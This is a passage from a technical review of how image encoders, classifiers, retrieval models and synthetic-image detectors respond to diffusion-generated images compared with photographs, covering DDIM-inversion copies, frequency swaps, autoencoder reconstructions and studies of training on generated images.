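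In *Detect Fake with Fake*, Otake, Fukuhara and colleagues (2024) tested two encoders, StableRep and SynCLR, that had been trained only on generated images. Linear probes on these encoders, trained to distinguish ProGAN images from photographs, had mean average precisions of 0.83 and 0.90 over a wide range of generators. Probes on CLIP and DINOv2, which had been trained on photographs, scored 0.84 and 0.86.

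Photographs were the unfamiliar kind of image for StableRep and SynCLR, yet probes separated them from generated images about as well as before. So a successful probe doesn't show which kind, if either, is out of distribution for an encoder. An encoder trained on plenty of both may separate them best, because it has learned "AI generated" as one more visual category. Some of its units might then respond to that category as others respond to mugs, and a description test that uses only generated images of the concept would activate them every time.

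## Photographs regenerated by a diffusion model as near-identical pairs

A probe may distinguish generated images from photographs because the two are composed differently, and even caption-matched pairs can differ in composition. Researchers can hold composition fixed by having a diffusion model produce a near-identical copy of a photograph. Both images then show, for example, the same mug in the same place under the same light, so any difference in a unit's response must come from the regeneration or from how the researchers stored the two files.

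Pairing also makes small effects easier to measure. Suppose a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of image, and the activations for a photograph and its copy have a correlation of $\rho$. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, or 0.32 if $\rho$ is 0.95. With fifty pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average difference is about ±0.09, compared with ±0.39 for fifty unrelated images of each kind.

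### DDIM inversion step by step

Cozzolino and colleagues made their copies by DDIM inversion. A denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) generates images without adding fresh random noise along the way, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. This makes it possible to run the process backwards from a photograph:

1. The encoder compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers, the latent.
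2. The denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, and the program uses that prediction to compute a slightly noisier latent. It repeats this up to a chosen depth $k$.
3. From there, the program removes noise step by step, as in ordinary generation.
4. The decoder turns the resulting latent into pixels.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same formula:

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{1-\beta_\tau}\left(\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\right) + \sqrt{\beta_\tau}\,\hat\epsilon$$

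Here $x_t$ is the latent at step $t$, $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise the denoiser predicts in it, and $\beta_t$ is the noise strength, which rises from 0 for a clean latent to almost 1 at the last step, $T$. The fraction in brackets estimates the clean latent, and the rest of the formula mixes that estimate with the predicted noise at the new strength. The step removes noise if $\tau$ is smaller than $t$ and adds noise if $\tau$ is larger.

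If a latent has a single value of 2, the predicted noise is 0.5 and the noise strength goes from 0 to 0.19, the noisier value is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.436 \times 0.5 = 2.018$. In the reverse step, the denoiser receives 2.018 instead of 2, so its prediction may differ slightly. If it predicts 0.5 again, the formula returns exactly 2. If it predicts 0.6, the formula returns 1.95. Such errors add up over many steps.

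An exact inversion would therefore return the original latent, and the copy would be identical to what the autoencoder alone produces. Any difference from the photograph that the autoencoder doesn't introduce is accumulated error. Ordinary generation uses the same denoiser, so its errors there may be similar, but this needs separate evidence.

The denoiser also receives a caption of the photograph. Generators usually exaggerate the caption's influence by classifier-free guidance:

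$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{none}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{caption}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

The two terms are the predictions without and with the caption, and $w$ is the guidance scale. Cozzolino and colleagues set it to 1, which uses the captioned prediction unchanged, because higher values tend to make copies drift from the photograph. According to *Semantic-Aware Reconstruction Error for Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), a caption used without extra guidance only steadies the inversion and doesn't change the content. But people who generate test images normally use stronger guidance. Sen Sarma and colleagues, for example, used 6.5 for their prompt-only images. Copies made at a scale of 1 will therefore lack any effect that stronger guidance has on a unit's activation.

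Researchers first used regenerated copies to detect generated images. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) reports that a diffusion model reconstructs generated images more closely than photographs, so the size of the reconstruction error helps distinguish the two. Cozzolino and colleagues instead kept the content fixed and examined what regeneration changed.

### The detectors used as a readout

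The team trained linear probes on frozen encoders and used the probes' scores to judge the copies. They did not record individual units. The training set came from the version of GenImage that Grommelt and colleagues had corrected for file format and size. It contained 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many ImageNet photographs. Every image entered the encoder at 224 by 224 pixels.

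The team tested the probes on images from ten generators and photographs from a different collection, RAISE, before testing them on the copies. The table gives AUCs for five of the generators and the average over all ten.

| Encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (used in training) | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Firefly | PixelDiT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.896 | 0.727 | 0.879 | 0.895 | 0.836 | 0.849 |
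| MetaCLIP | 0.974 | 0.951 | 0.822 | 0.851 | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| DINOv3, base size | 0.860 | 0.930 | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.973 | 0.896 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.979 | 0.987 | 0.811 | 0.769 | 0.989 | 0.941 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

PixelDiT has no autoencoder, so the probes can't have detected its images by the traces of a latent decoder. They might have detected a shared style or traces of the diffusion process. A near-identical copy has the same style as its photograph, so comparing the two can separate these explanations.

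### The score rises before the picture changes

The team took 1,000 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. They made copies at a series of depths with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, using at most 50 steps. They compared each copy with its photograph using PSNR, which depends on the average squared difference between pixels, and LPIPS, which uses a trained network to estimate perceptual difference.

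Both measures stayed almost flat until $k$ reached about half of $T$ and then got worse. The detector's average score rose much earlier. It passed 0.5, the threshold for labeling an image as generated, while the copies were still nearly identical to the photographs, so composition and style can't explain the early rise.

Cozzolino and colleagues think it unlikely that the detector is responding to errors that occur only in inversion, because it was trained on fully generated images and never on inverted ones. The copies must share something with ordinary generated images, or at least change the features in a similar direction. General loss of quality is also a poor explanation. When the team blurred, resized and compressed photographs and added noise to them, the DINOv3 detector still almost never labelled them as generated.

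The steep rise in the score may exaggerate the change in the features, however. A probe converts its weighted sum of activations, $z$, into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When $z$ goes from −3 to 3, the score goes from 0.05 to 0.95. Tiny shifts in a thousand units can change $z$ that much, as calculated earlier for linear probes.

LPIPS compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of an image classifier and pools the squared differences. It hardly grows up to half of $T$, which suggests that the activations in those layers are, on the whole, not moving much further from those for the photograph. They could still be moving in a more consistent direction from one image to the next, which a probe would detect. Because LPIPS pools over many channels, it could also miss a large shift in a few of them.

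### Swapping low and high frequencies

To find where in the spectrum the cue lies, the team built hybrids from each photograph and its copy at $k = 0.4T$, made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. One kind of hybrid takes everything below a cut-off frequency $f_c$ from the photograph and everything above it from the copy:

$$h = L_{f_c}(\text{photograph}) + \big[\text{copy} - L_{f_c}(\text{copy})\big]$$

The filter $L_{f_c}$ keeps only frequencies below the cut-off. The other kind of hybrid swaps the roles. The team used only the photographs whose copies the detector had labelled as generated, more than half of the total.

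When an image combined low frequencies from the copy with high frequencies from the photograph, the detector's score rose rapidly as the cut-off increased, then levelled off at about 0.25 cycles per pixel. When the low frequencies came from the photograph instead, the score fell, and replacing only the band from 0 to 0.05 cycles per pixel was enough to change the classification from generated to photograph. The pattern was similar for MetaCLIP 2 and for two versions of DINOv3, one frozen and one lightly fine-tuned. Cozzolino and colleagues conclude that these detectors rely mainly on low to middle frequencies.

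Part of this result comes from shrinking the images from 512 to 224 pixels. This removes spatial frequencies above about 0.22 cycles per original pixel, so the score would level off near there regardless of what the encoder responded to. Assuming the team measured the cut-off on the full-size images, the plateau is weak evidence about whether an encoder would use finer detail if it received any.

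The effect of the lowest band is much more informative. This band covers less than 1 per cent of all the frequencies in the image and contains only waves at least 20 pixels long, or about 9 pixels after shrinking. Resizing therefore doesn't remove this part of the difference. A unit that responds to coarse shapes, such as the outline of a mug's handle, could still be affected, even though low-frequency content works well for classifiers. This doesn't establish how much the unit's activation would change.

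In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro and colleagues copied photographs using a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 designed for inpainting, which means filling in a marked area of a picture. They marked no area, so the model regenerated the whole image with the same content. They then averaged the spectra of the differences between 2,000 photographs and these "self-conditioned" copies. The copies differed from the photographs even at the lowest frequencies, unlike copies that had only passed through the autoencoder.

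Because this method doesn't use inversion, it avoids the objection that the differences are only inversion errors. But the spectrum of a difference image includes random changes as well as systematic ones. If regeneration made a wall slightly lighter in half of the copies and slightly darker in the other half, the difference images would have low-frequency power, yet a unit's average activation might stay the same.

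### Less variation in the latents

Cozzolino and colleagues also looked for a change in the latents before decoding. They cut the latents into blocks and computed how the values in a block vary together over the whole set of images. The result is a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ give the variance along $D$ perpendicular directions. The effective dimensionality measures how evenly the variance is spread over these directions:

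$$\mathrm{ED} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{D} p_j \ln p_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

With two equal eigenvalues, each $p_j$ is 0.5 and the effective dimensionality is 2. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum in the exponent is 0.325 and the effective dimensionality is 1.38. The data still vary in two directions, but nearly all of the variation is along one of them. Eigenvalues of 18 and 2 give the same result, so the measure does not depend on total variance, which the team reported separately.

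For blocks from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 cells, the effective dimensionality fell as $k$ increased, reached its lowest point at about $0.75T$, and then partly recovered, probably because copies from such noisy latents depart from the original content. The average variance also fell with depth. The team takes this as evidence that diffusion models cover only part of the variety found in photographs.

The denoiser may also reduce variation by averaging. Like the decoder that blurs a dark hair across two pixels, it learns to minimise squared error, so its predictions tend towards the average of the possible answers, which varies less than the answers themselves. Taking enough small steps can restore the lost variation, but 50 may be too few. The loss of variation could therefore depend on the number of steps as well as on the generator, and repeating the measurement with 500 steps would show how much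 the number of steps matters.

Less variation among latents might mean that a unit's activations also vary less. As the calculations for *CoSy* showed, this can raise or lower an AUC even when the average activation is right. But latents are not a vision model's features, and most of the lost variation may be in directions that barely affect a particular unit.

### Passing a photograph through the autoencoder alone

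At a depth of zero, a copy goes through the encoder and decoder without denoising. This had little effect on the DINOv3 detector, which correctly recognised 97.9 per cent of photographs before a pass through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 95.5 per cent after. Since the score rises so much with inversion and denoising, most of the rise must come from those steps.

Zhou and colleagues found that probes on several recent encoders flagged few autoencoder reconstructions as generated. But the test images came from DDA-COCO, a dataset introduced in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025). Chen's team had replaced the highest frequencies of each reconstruction with those of the photograph, which may have removed some of the decoder's traces. Cozzolino and colleagues describe no such replacement in their test and still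 found only a small change, so the two results together support the conclusion better than either alone.

Chen and colleagues made the replacement because even an autoencoder copy differs from its photograph in an unwanted way. JPEG compression has usually removed fine detail from the photograph, and the decoder puts fine detail back. A forensic detector called SAFE, which works on frequencies, flagged 93 per cent of ordinary reconstructions, but far fewer once the team had removed a small part of their highest frequencies. On DDA-COCO it flagged almost none:

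| Detector | Photographs recognised | Reconstructions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| Ojha and colleagues' probe on CLIP | 99.2% | 3.6% |
| Detector trained on ordinary reconstructions | 99.8% | 86.6% |
| Detector trained on frequency-matched reconstructions | 96.8% | 94.3% |

The first row shows a risk in measuring a unit on near-identical pairs. If the photograph is a JPEG and its copy is not, the compression may make a unit tuned to fine detail respond differently to the two. Replacing the copy's high frequencies removes this problem but also removes any traces the decoder left in that band. Starting from uncompressed photographs would avoid the problem and keep those traces.

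The third detector in the table comes from Rajan, Ojha and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*. They passed about 179,000 photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model and trained all the layers of a ResNet-50 to tell the reconstructions from the originals. The detector also recognised fully generated images from other latent diffusion models.

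Rajan and colleagues also trained a detector on pictures drawn by computer programs, which look nothing like photographs, and on reconstructions of those pictures. The detector worked on natural-looking images too. The decoder's traces therefore seem to depend little on what an image shows, so their effect on a unit would largely cancel in a comparison of its responses to generated mugs and generated bowls.

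The effect may differ between generators. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), which repeated the experiment, reports that photographs passed through a generator's autoencoder took on frequency characteristics similar to those of that generator's own images. Detectors trained on one autoencoder's output worked well on images from generators that use that autoencoder and poorly on images from others.

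### Training on different kinds of pair

Guillaro and colleagues compared ways of pairing photographs with generated images by training the same detector, a fully fine-tuned DINOv2, on each kind of pair. When they generated the partner from a description of the photograph, the detector reached an average AUC of 0.935 over ten test sets but an accuracy of only 61.9 per cent. Autoencoder copies gave 0.946 and 80.7 per cent, and self-conditioned copies gave 0.947 and 81.4 per cent. Matching the content mostly improved accuracy and hardly changed AUC, which measures how well the detector ranks the images.

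By those figures, adding the diffusion process to the autoencoder barely improved accuracy. The gain was larger when the team also trained on images in which the generator had replaced an object. Accuracy was then 83.9 per cent with autoencoder copies and 92.2 per cent with self-conditioned copies.

A linear probe trained on the self-conditioned pairs did much worse than a fully fine-tuned network, with AUCs of 0.808 and 0.990 respectively for a variant of DINOv2. The team suggests that this is because the last layer mostly represents content, while the images in each pair differ in low-level traces found in earlier layers.

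This seems to conflict with the results from the DINOv3 probes, whose scores rose on near-identical copies. But those probes were trained on fully generated images, which differ from photographs in many ways, and DINOv3 is a newer encoder with different training data. The low AUC is still a reason to expect that regenerating a photograph with its content held fixed changes late features less than the AUC of 0.988 for ordinary generated images suggests.

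### What similar copies do to units

Experiments on regenerated photographs give more direct evidence about individual units than the detector score does. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) added random noise to 4,352 photographs of animals and removed it with a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Fourteen classifiers trained on ImageNet lost between 0.7 and 2.1 percentage points of accuracy. CLIP, used without training on ImageNet, lost 4.9 points. The correct output unit therefore nearly always remained the most active. However, the procedure regenerated only the background and kept the animal's original pixels. A unit's activation can also fall considerably without changing the predicted class.

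Sen Sarma and colleagues did record hidden units. For the copies they made from a photograph and a prompt together, they set Stable Diffusion 1.5 to add noise about a third of the way and then denoise. The noise was random, and the guidance scale was 12, far above the 1 that Cozzolino and colleagues chose to keep the content stable. The average falls in units whose labels matched an object in the photograph appeared earlier. The medians show how different the two datasets are:

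| Photographs | Average fall | Median fall | Comparisons in which the photograph gave the higher activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN2012 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 74.0% |
| ADE20K | 0.41 | 0.10 | 53.6% |

On ADE20K, the response typically changed little and was higher for the photograph only slightly more often than not, so a minority of large falls must account for most of the average fall. We would expect this if the generator occasionally spoiled or removed an object. On SUN2012, the response fell in most comparisons. This might be due to an effect of generation on these units or to the visible distortion of low-resolution photographs, and we can't tell which from a single depth with strong guidance.

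### Recording every unit along the sequence

No published study appears to have recorded the units of an ordinary vision model along the sequence of depths that Cozzolino and colleagues used. The experiment would need no new methods. For unit $i$ and depth $k$, a researcher would compute

$$\delta_i(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{a_i(x_n^{(k)}) - a_i(x_n)}{s_i},$$

where $x_n$ is a photograph, $x_n^{(k)}$ is its copy at depth $k$, $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of its activations on photographs. The value at $k = 0$ is the effect of the autoencoder alone, and any further change is due to the inversion and denoising. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.01, small enough to measure shifts that would hardly matter in practice.

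Three units might give these results (the numbers are invented):

| Unit | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.2T$ | $k = 0.4T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Unit A responds to copies as it does to photographs. Unit B responds to something that the autoencoder changes, so the shift in its response might disappear with a generator that has a different autoencoder or none. Unit C responds to something that changes during inversion and denoising. If its shift shrank with more steps, inversion error would be the likely cause. If self-conditioned copies produced the same shift, ordinary generation probably would too.

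The sequence should stop at about $0.6T$, because the content may change beyond that point. The researcher should also report how much the differences vary between photographs, since opposite changes can cancel in the average. JPEG copies of the same photographs would provide a baseline for comparison, because a shift of 0.05 is of little concern if ordinary compression causes a shift of 0.10.

If most units resembled A, the detector's rising score would come from many negligible shifts added together. If a few resembled C, researchers would know which units not to test with generated images, at least from that generator. Cozzolino and colleagues inverted only Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, two older models of similar design. Their probes also recognised images from newer generators, but the team leaves open whether the probes used the same cues, so researchers might have to identify the affected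 units again for each generator.

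## How image classifiers and retrieval models handle generated images

Few researchers have recorded individual units on generated images, but many have measured how well whole models perform on them. For a classifier, the usual measure is accuracy. An ImageNet classifier's answer for an image is the class whose output unit has the highest activation. For an image of class $c$, the answer is correct if

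$$a_c > a_j \quad \text{for every other class } j.$$

Classification accuracy depends on how different output units compare on the same image, whereas a test of a unit's description compares that unit's activations on different images. If every output unit were half as active on generated images as on photographs, accuracy would stay the same. Accuracy can also fall while every unit works normally, because the generator drew the wrong object. Accuracy is therefore indirect evidence about how output units respond to generated images, and even less direct evidence about hidden units.

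### Accuracy on generated images

Early results suggested that classifiers recognise generated images less reliably than photographs. Stöckl (2022), in *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, made ten images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of 861 ImageNet classes. A vision transformer that correctly classifies 88.55 per cent of ImageNet photographs recognised an average of 4.16 of the ten images per class. The average was 7.18 for buildings but 2.72 for animals, and the model recognised none of the images for 162 of the 376 animal classes.

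The prompts probably explain much of this. Stöckl's prompts were definitions from WordNet, the dictionary-like database that ImageNet takes its classes from. The definition of a dog begins "a member of the genus Canis" and never uses the word "dog". A generator may well draw a different animal when given the definition of a rare ferret or insect.

Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, measured how much ambiguous prompts lower a classifier's accuracy on generated images. Their classifier, a residual network trained on ImageNet, correctly classified 80.8 per cent of photographs and 68.5 per cent of images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the class names. For "drake", the generator drew the musician instead of a duck. The team looked through the 300 classes with the lowest accuracy and clarified the prompts for the 105 where ambiguity was the only problem. Overall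 accuracy on generated images rose to 72.2 per cent, which means an average gain of about 35 points in those 105 classes.

The team then made the images more varied. They lowered the guidance scale from 7.5 to 2.5, and in another set they gave every image its own prompt by adding random phrases such as "partially occluded" or "overexposed". To measure variety, they averaged the squared distances between the images' CLIP vectors and the centre of their class. The table gives this measure relative to photographs, along with two accuracies.

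| Images | Variety | Accuracy on these images after training on photographs | Accuracy on photographs after training on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1.00 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Clarified prompts, guidance 7.5 | 0.41 | 72.2% | 26.3% |
| Clarified prompts, guidance 2.5 | 0.69 | 59.2% | 43.4% |
| Randomly varied prompts | 0.84 | 50.9% | 45.3% |

The photograph-trained classifier did worse on generated images as they became more varied. High accuracy on generated images may therefore partly reflect a generator that produces similar, easy images. But variety can't be the whole explanation, because photographs were the most varied set and the classifier did best on them. At low guidance, the generator may not show its subject clearly, and a small, half-hidden object is hard to recognise in any image. The classifier may also do worse on generated images simply because they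 are generated. These accuracies can't show which explanation is right.

The gap also depends on the model. Marwood and colleagues computed the centre of each class in CLIP space from photographs, then gave each test image the label of the nearest centre. This method correctly labelled 75.1 per cent of photographs and 76.6 per cent of images generated at guidance 7.5. Accuracy was no lower on generated images, even though a linear probe on CLIP's features can often tell them from photographs.

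### Fitting the prompts to ImageNet

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to generate images closer to ImageNet photographs, as starting points for testing classifiers on gradually increasing snow, fog and changes of style. A ResNet-50 correctly classified 68 per cent of the images Stable Diffusion produced from the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the class name. The team elsewhere gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs as 80 per cent, but this is only a rough baseline because the generated images covered 100 randomly chosen classes.

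To narrow the gap, the team used textual inversion, which finds a new "word" for each class. A text encoder represents every word of a prompt as a vector. Textual inversion leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts one new vector $v$ until the denoiser predicts the noise in ImageNet photographs of the class as accurately as possible:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y(v)) \rVert^2$$

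This is the training loss of a latent diffusion model, except that $y(v)$ is a prompt containing the new word and only $v$ can change. A word fitted to the "coffee mug" class might represent mugs as they appear in ImageNet, with cluttered desks and poor lighting.

With the fitted words, accuracy rose from 68 to 74 per cent, and the Fréchet inception distance to ImageNet fell from 33.8 to 27.1. This distance compares the means and covariances of two sets of image features and is 0 when both match. The six-point gain in accuracy is about half of the shortfall from the rough baseline. Since the denoiser and decoder stayed the same, the gain must come from what the generator drew and how it composed the picture.

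Selecting images can have an even larger effect. For the final benchmark, Dünkel and colleagues filtered out images that no longer showed their class. The filter compared each image twice with text and twice with the features of the unaltered image, and discarded it if two of the four comparisons flagged it. On the unaltered images that remained, a ResNet-50 was 91 per cent accurate, and the other classifiers scored between 81 and 94 per cent.

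On images that people had labelled, the filter caught 88 per cent of those that didn't show the class but also discarded 12 per cent of those that did. The team's stated settings imply that they generated about 70,000 images at each level of alteration, of which the benchmark keeps 32,028. If the discarded images were the less typical ones, those that remained would be easier than average. Images generated in much the same way looked harder than photographs before filtering and easier after it, although the two sets of 100 classes may differ.

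Filtering can also keep the wrong images. When Marwood and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for nails, it generated screws, nuts and bolts. In CLIP space, 84 per cent of these images were closest to the text for "nail", compared with 58 per cent of ImageNet's photographs of nails. A filter based on CLIP's image-text match would have kept the screws, and a unit that correctly didn't respond to them would have looked like a poor nail detector.

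In *Diversity is Definitely Needed*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2023) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new final layer to CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog". The network correctly classified 76.6 per cent of the photographs and 63.8 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team had shrunk the generated images from 512 pixels to 32. If the resizing program smoothed them first, it removed all frequencies above about 0.03 cycles per original pixel, including all the decoder's periodic peaks. In that case, fine decoder traces can't explain the 13-point gap, which must come from content, style or some coarser trace of generation.

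### Retrieval models rank generated images first

A text-image retrieval model scores every image in a collection for relevance to a caption and ranks the images by that score. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, tested whether such models favour generated images. They used Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two collections in which each photograph has five captions, and made a partner for each photograph:

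1. A language model merged the five captions into one description.
2. Stable Diffusion XL generated several images from the description with different random seeds.
3. A CLIP image encoder compared these images with the photograph, and the team kept the most similar one.

They then mixed the generated images with the photographs and searched with the original captions. The table shows the percentage of captions for which the matching photograph, or its generated partner, came first.

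| Model | Flickr30k, photograph | Flickr30k, generated | MSCOCO, photograph | MSCOCO, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSE | 26.4 | 32.0 | 19.3 | 22.1 |
| NAAF | 21.9 | 27.8 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| FLAVA | 8.9 | 61.3 | 20.5 | 44.1 |
| ALIGN | 35.8 | 41.6 | 30.7 | 34.8 |
| BEIT-3 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 34.9 | 34.6 |
| ViLT | 28.6 | 32.7 | 26.6 | 29.9 |

On Flickr30k, five of the six models ranked the generated image first more often, FLAVA by a wide margin. But when five annotators judged which image in each pair was more relevant to the caption, they chose the photograph in 46 per cent of Flickr30k cases and the generated image in 14 per cent, and called the rest equal. The results for MSCOCO were almost the same.

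FLAVA scored 38.7 on NDCG@1, a measure of whether the right image comes first, when it searched only the Flickr30k photographs, and 41.6 when it searched only the generated images. It ranked both kinds about equally well on their own, yet in the mixed collection it put the generated image first seven times as often as the photograph. We would see this pattern if every generated image received roughly the same increase in score, which is the kind of shift that can distort *CoSy* scores.

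The preference for generated images may be partly due to how they were chosen. Each was the one of several attempts that CLIP rated most similar to the paired photograph, while each pair had only one candidate photograph. CLIP compared the images with the photograph, not the caption, but similarity to the photograph is probably correlated with relevance to the caption.

Even a small correlation between similarity and relevance would make the generated image outrank the photograph in more than half of pairs. Suppose the team chose each photograph's generated partner from five candidates, whose relevance scores vary as much as those of the photographs. The most similar of five candidates is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in similarity, so if similarity and relevance have a correlation of $r$, selection raises the partner's relevance score by an average of $1.16\,r$ standard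 deviations. The partner would outrank the photograph in 53 per cent of pairs with a correlation of 0.1, and in 60 per cent with 0.3. In the actual results for Flickr30k, among captions for which one of the two matching images ranked first, it was the generated image in 53 to 56 per cent of cases for VSE, NAAF, ALIGN and ViLT, and in 87 per cent for FLAVA. Selection could therefore explain the modest preferences of the first four models, but could hardly explain FLAVA's.

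The annotators' judgements leave this question open, because selection could raise a model's score without making an image look more relevant to people. Repeating the search with randomly chosen partners would settle it.

Xu and colleagues instead argue that generators add some common information to their images. They retrained VSE to stop favouring generated images and compared each image's vector before and after. The vectors changed in similar ways even when the images showed very different subjects. Adding the reverse of this change to the photographs' vectors ranked them above the generated images. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the retraining lowered relevance scores. Reversing its effect should therefore raise the score of almost any image, whether or not generated images contain the supposed information.

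The preference also grew as the team replaced more of VSE's training photographs with generated images. *Generative Ghost* (2025) reports the same for video retrieval, and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines how fine-tuning affects a similar preference in text search. Two models with the same architecture could therefore have different origin effects if one was trained on more generated images. The retrieval results don't show which units are responsible, because small shifts in many features could together change the ranking, as they can change the output of a linear probe.

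### Newer generators are worse sources of training images

The last column of the table from Marwood and colleagues reports the usual test in reverse, with a classifier trained on generated images and tested on photographs. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* applies this reversed test to thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. The team chose 200 ImageNet classes and generated 500 images per class with each generator, using the class name as the prompt. They trained a new ResNet-50 on each generator's images, then tested it on ImageNet photographs and on fresh images from the same generator. The table shows six of the thirteen generators.

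| Training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

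The decline is large, though not perfectly steady. Qwen-Image follows prompts far better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, but its images were much less useful for recognising photographs. Object detection and segmentation showed the same trend.

The team also trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on the generated images, which it classified more accurately the newer the generator. Both results make sense if newer generators draw each class clearly but in only a few ways. Their images often show the main object in the centre against a plain or blurred background. A network can learn to classify such images using a few cues that often fail in ordinary photographs.

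Classifiers trained on the generated images did better on photographs when the generator worked from a language model's two- or three-sentence description of each ImageNet photograph rather than from class names alone. The gain was largest for the generators that had done poorly with class names. This suggests that the newer generators can produce more varied scenes but seldom do so unless the prompt describes them.

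Hennicke and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real*, investigated which layers of a network cause such failures. They trained one ResNet-50 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and another on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of the same classes. The first correctly classified 87.8 per cent of test photographs, and the second 64.8 per cent. They then built mixed networks by taking the first layers from one network and retraining the rest on the other kind of image. They counted 18 layers in each network, most of them blocks of several convolutions.

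Taking the first 14 layers from the photograph-trained network and training the rest on generated images raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points. Also taking layers 15 to 17 from the photograph-trained network raised it by another 18.4 points. In the opposite experiment, taking the first 16 layers from the network trained on generated images and training only the last two on photographs lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. Early and middle units learned from generated images were therefore almost as useful for recognising photographs as units learned from photographs.

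This is mildly reassuring about early units, which seemed the most exposed to differences in the spectrum. But it doesn't show that an early unit activates equally on both kinds of image. The later layers were trained after the early ones were fixed, so they could have adapted to a consistent shift in the early activations.

### Texture, shape and frequency

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* investigated what was wrong with the generated images by training classifiers that could use only part of the information in them. To test shape, it converted every image to a depth map, which records the distance to each point but no colour or surface texture. To test texture, it used BagNet, a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so can't use the overall layout. Both tests compared training on generated images with training on photographs.

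The gap between generated images and photographs was much smaller for shape than for texture. It was also smaller for depth maps, which remove texture, than for colour images. Detailed captions improved the results for shape but hardly improved those for texture. This makes sense because a caption can specify where a dog sits but not the fine structure of its fur.

The experiments by Hennicke and colleagues complicate this conclusion. The researchers removed local texture by repainting both photographs and generated images in the style of various paintings, and the gap in accuracy grew from 23.0 to 25.1 points. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because repainting adds new textures while a depth map has none, and the studies used different classes and mostly different generators. Still, poor texture can't be the main problem in every case.

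The frequency tests had the same form. The low-pass filter kept only the lowest fifth of the frequency range, and the high-pass filter kept only the highest fifth. Classifiers trained on low-pass generated images did about as well on low-pass photographs as expected from the results for full images. The gap was wider with high-pass images, and detailed captions did little to reduce it.

The team then tested the autoencoder by itself. They passed the ImageNet photographs through three generators' autoencoders, trained classifiers on the output and tested the classifiers on unaltered photographs.

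| Training photographs | Full image | High-pass | Low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| FLUX autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Encoding and decoding photographs with the generators' autoencoders lowered scores by about 14 points at the highest frequencies, but by less than two points at low frequencies. A unit that relies on the finest detail may therefore respond differently to any image these decoders produce. On full images, scores fell by only 2.4 to 3.3 points. A classifier trained on FLUX dev's own images scored 53.7 points below one trained on photographs, so the autoencoder accounts for little of that gap.

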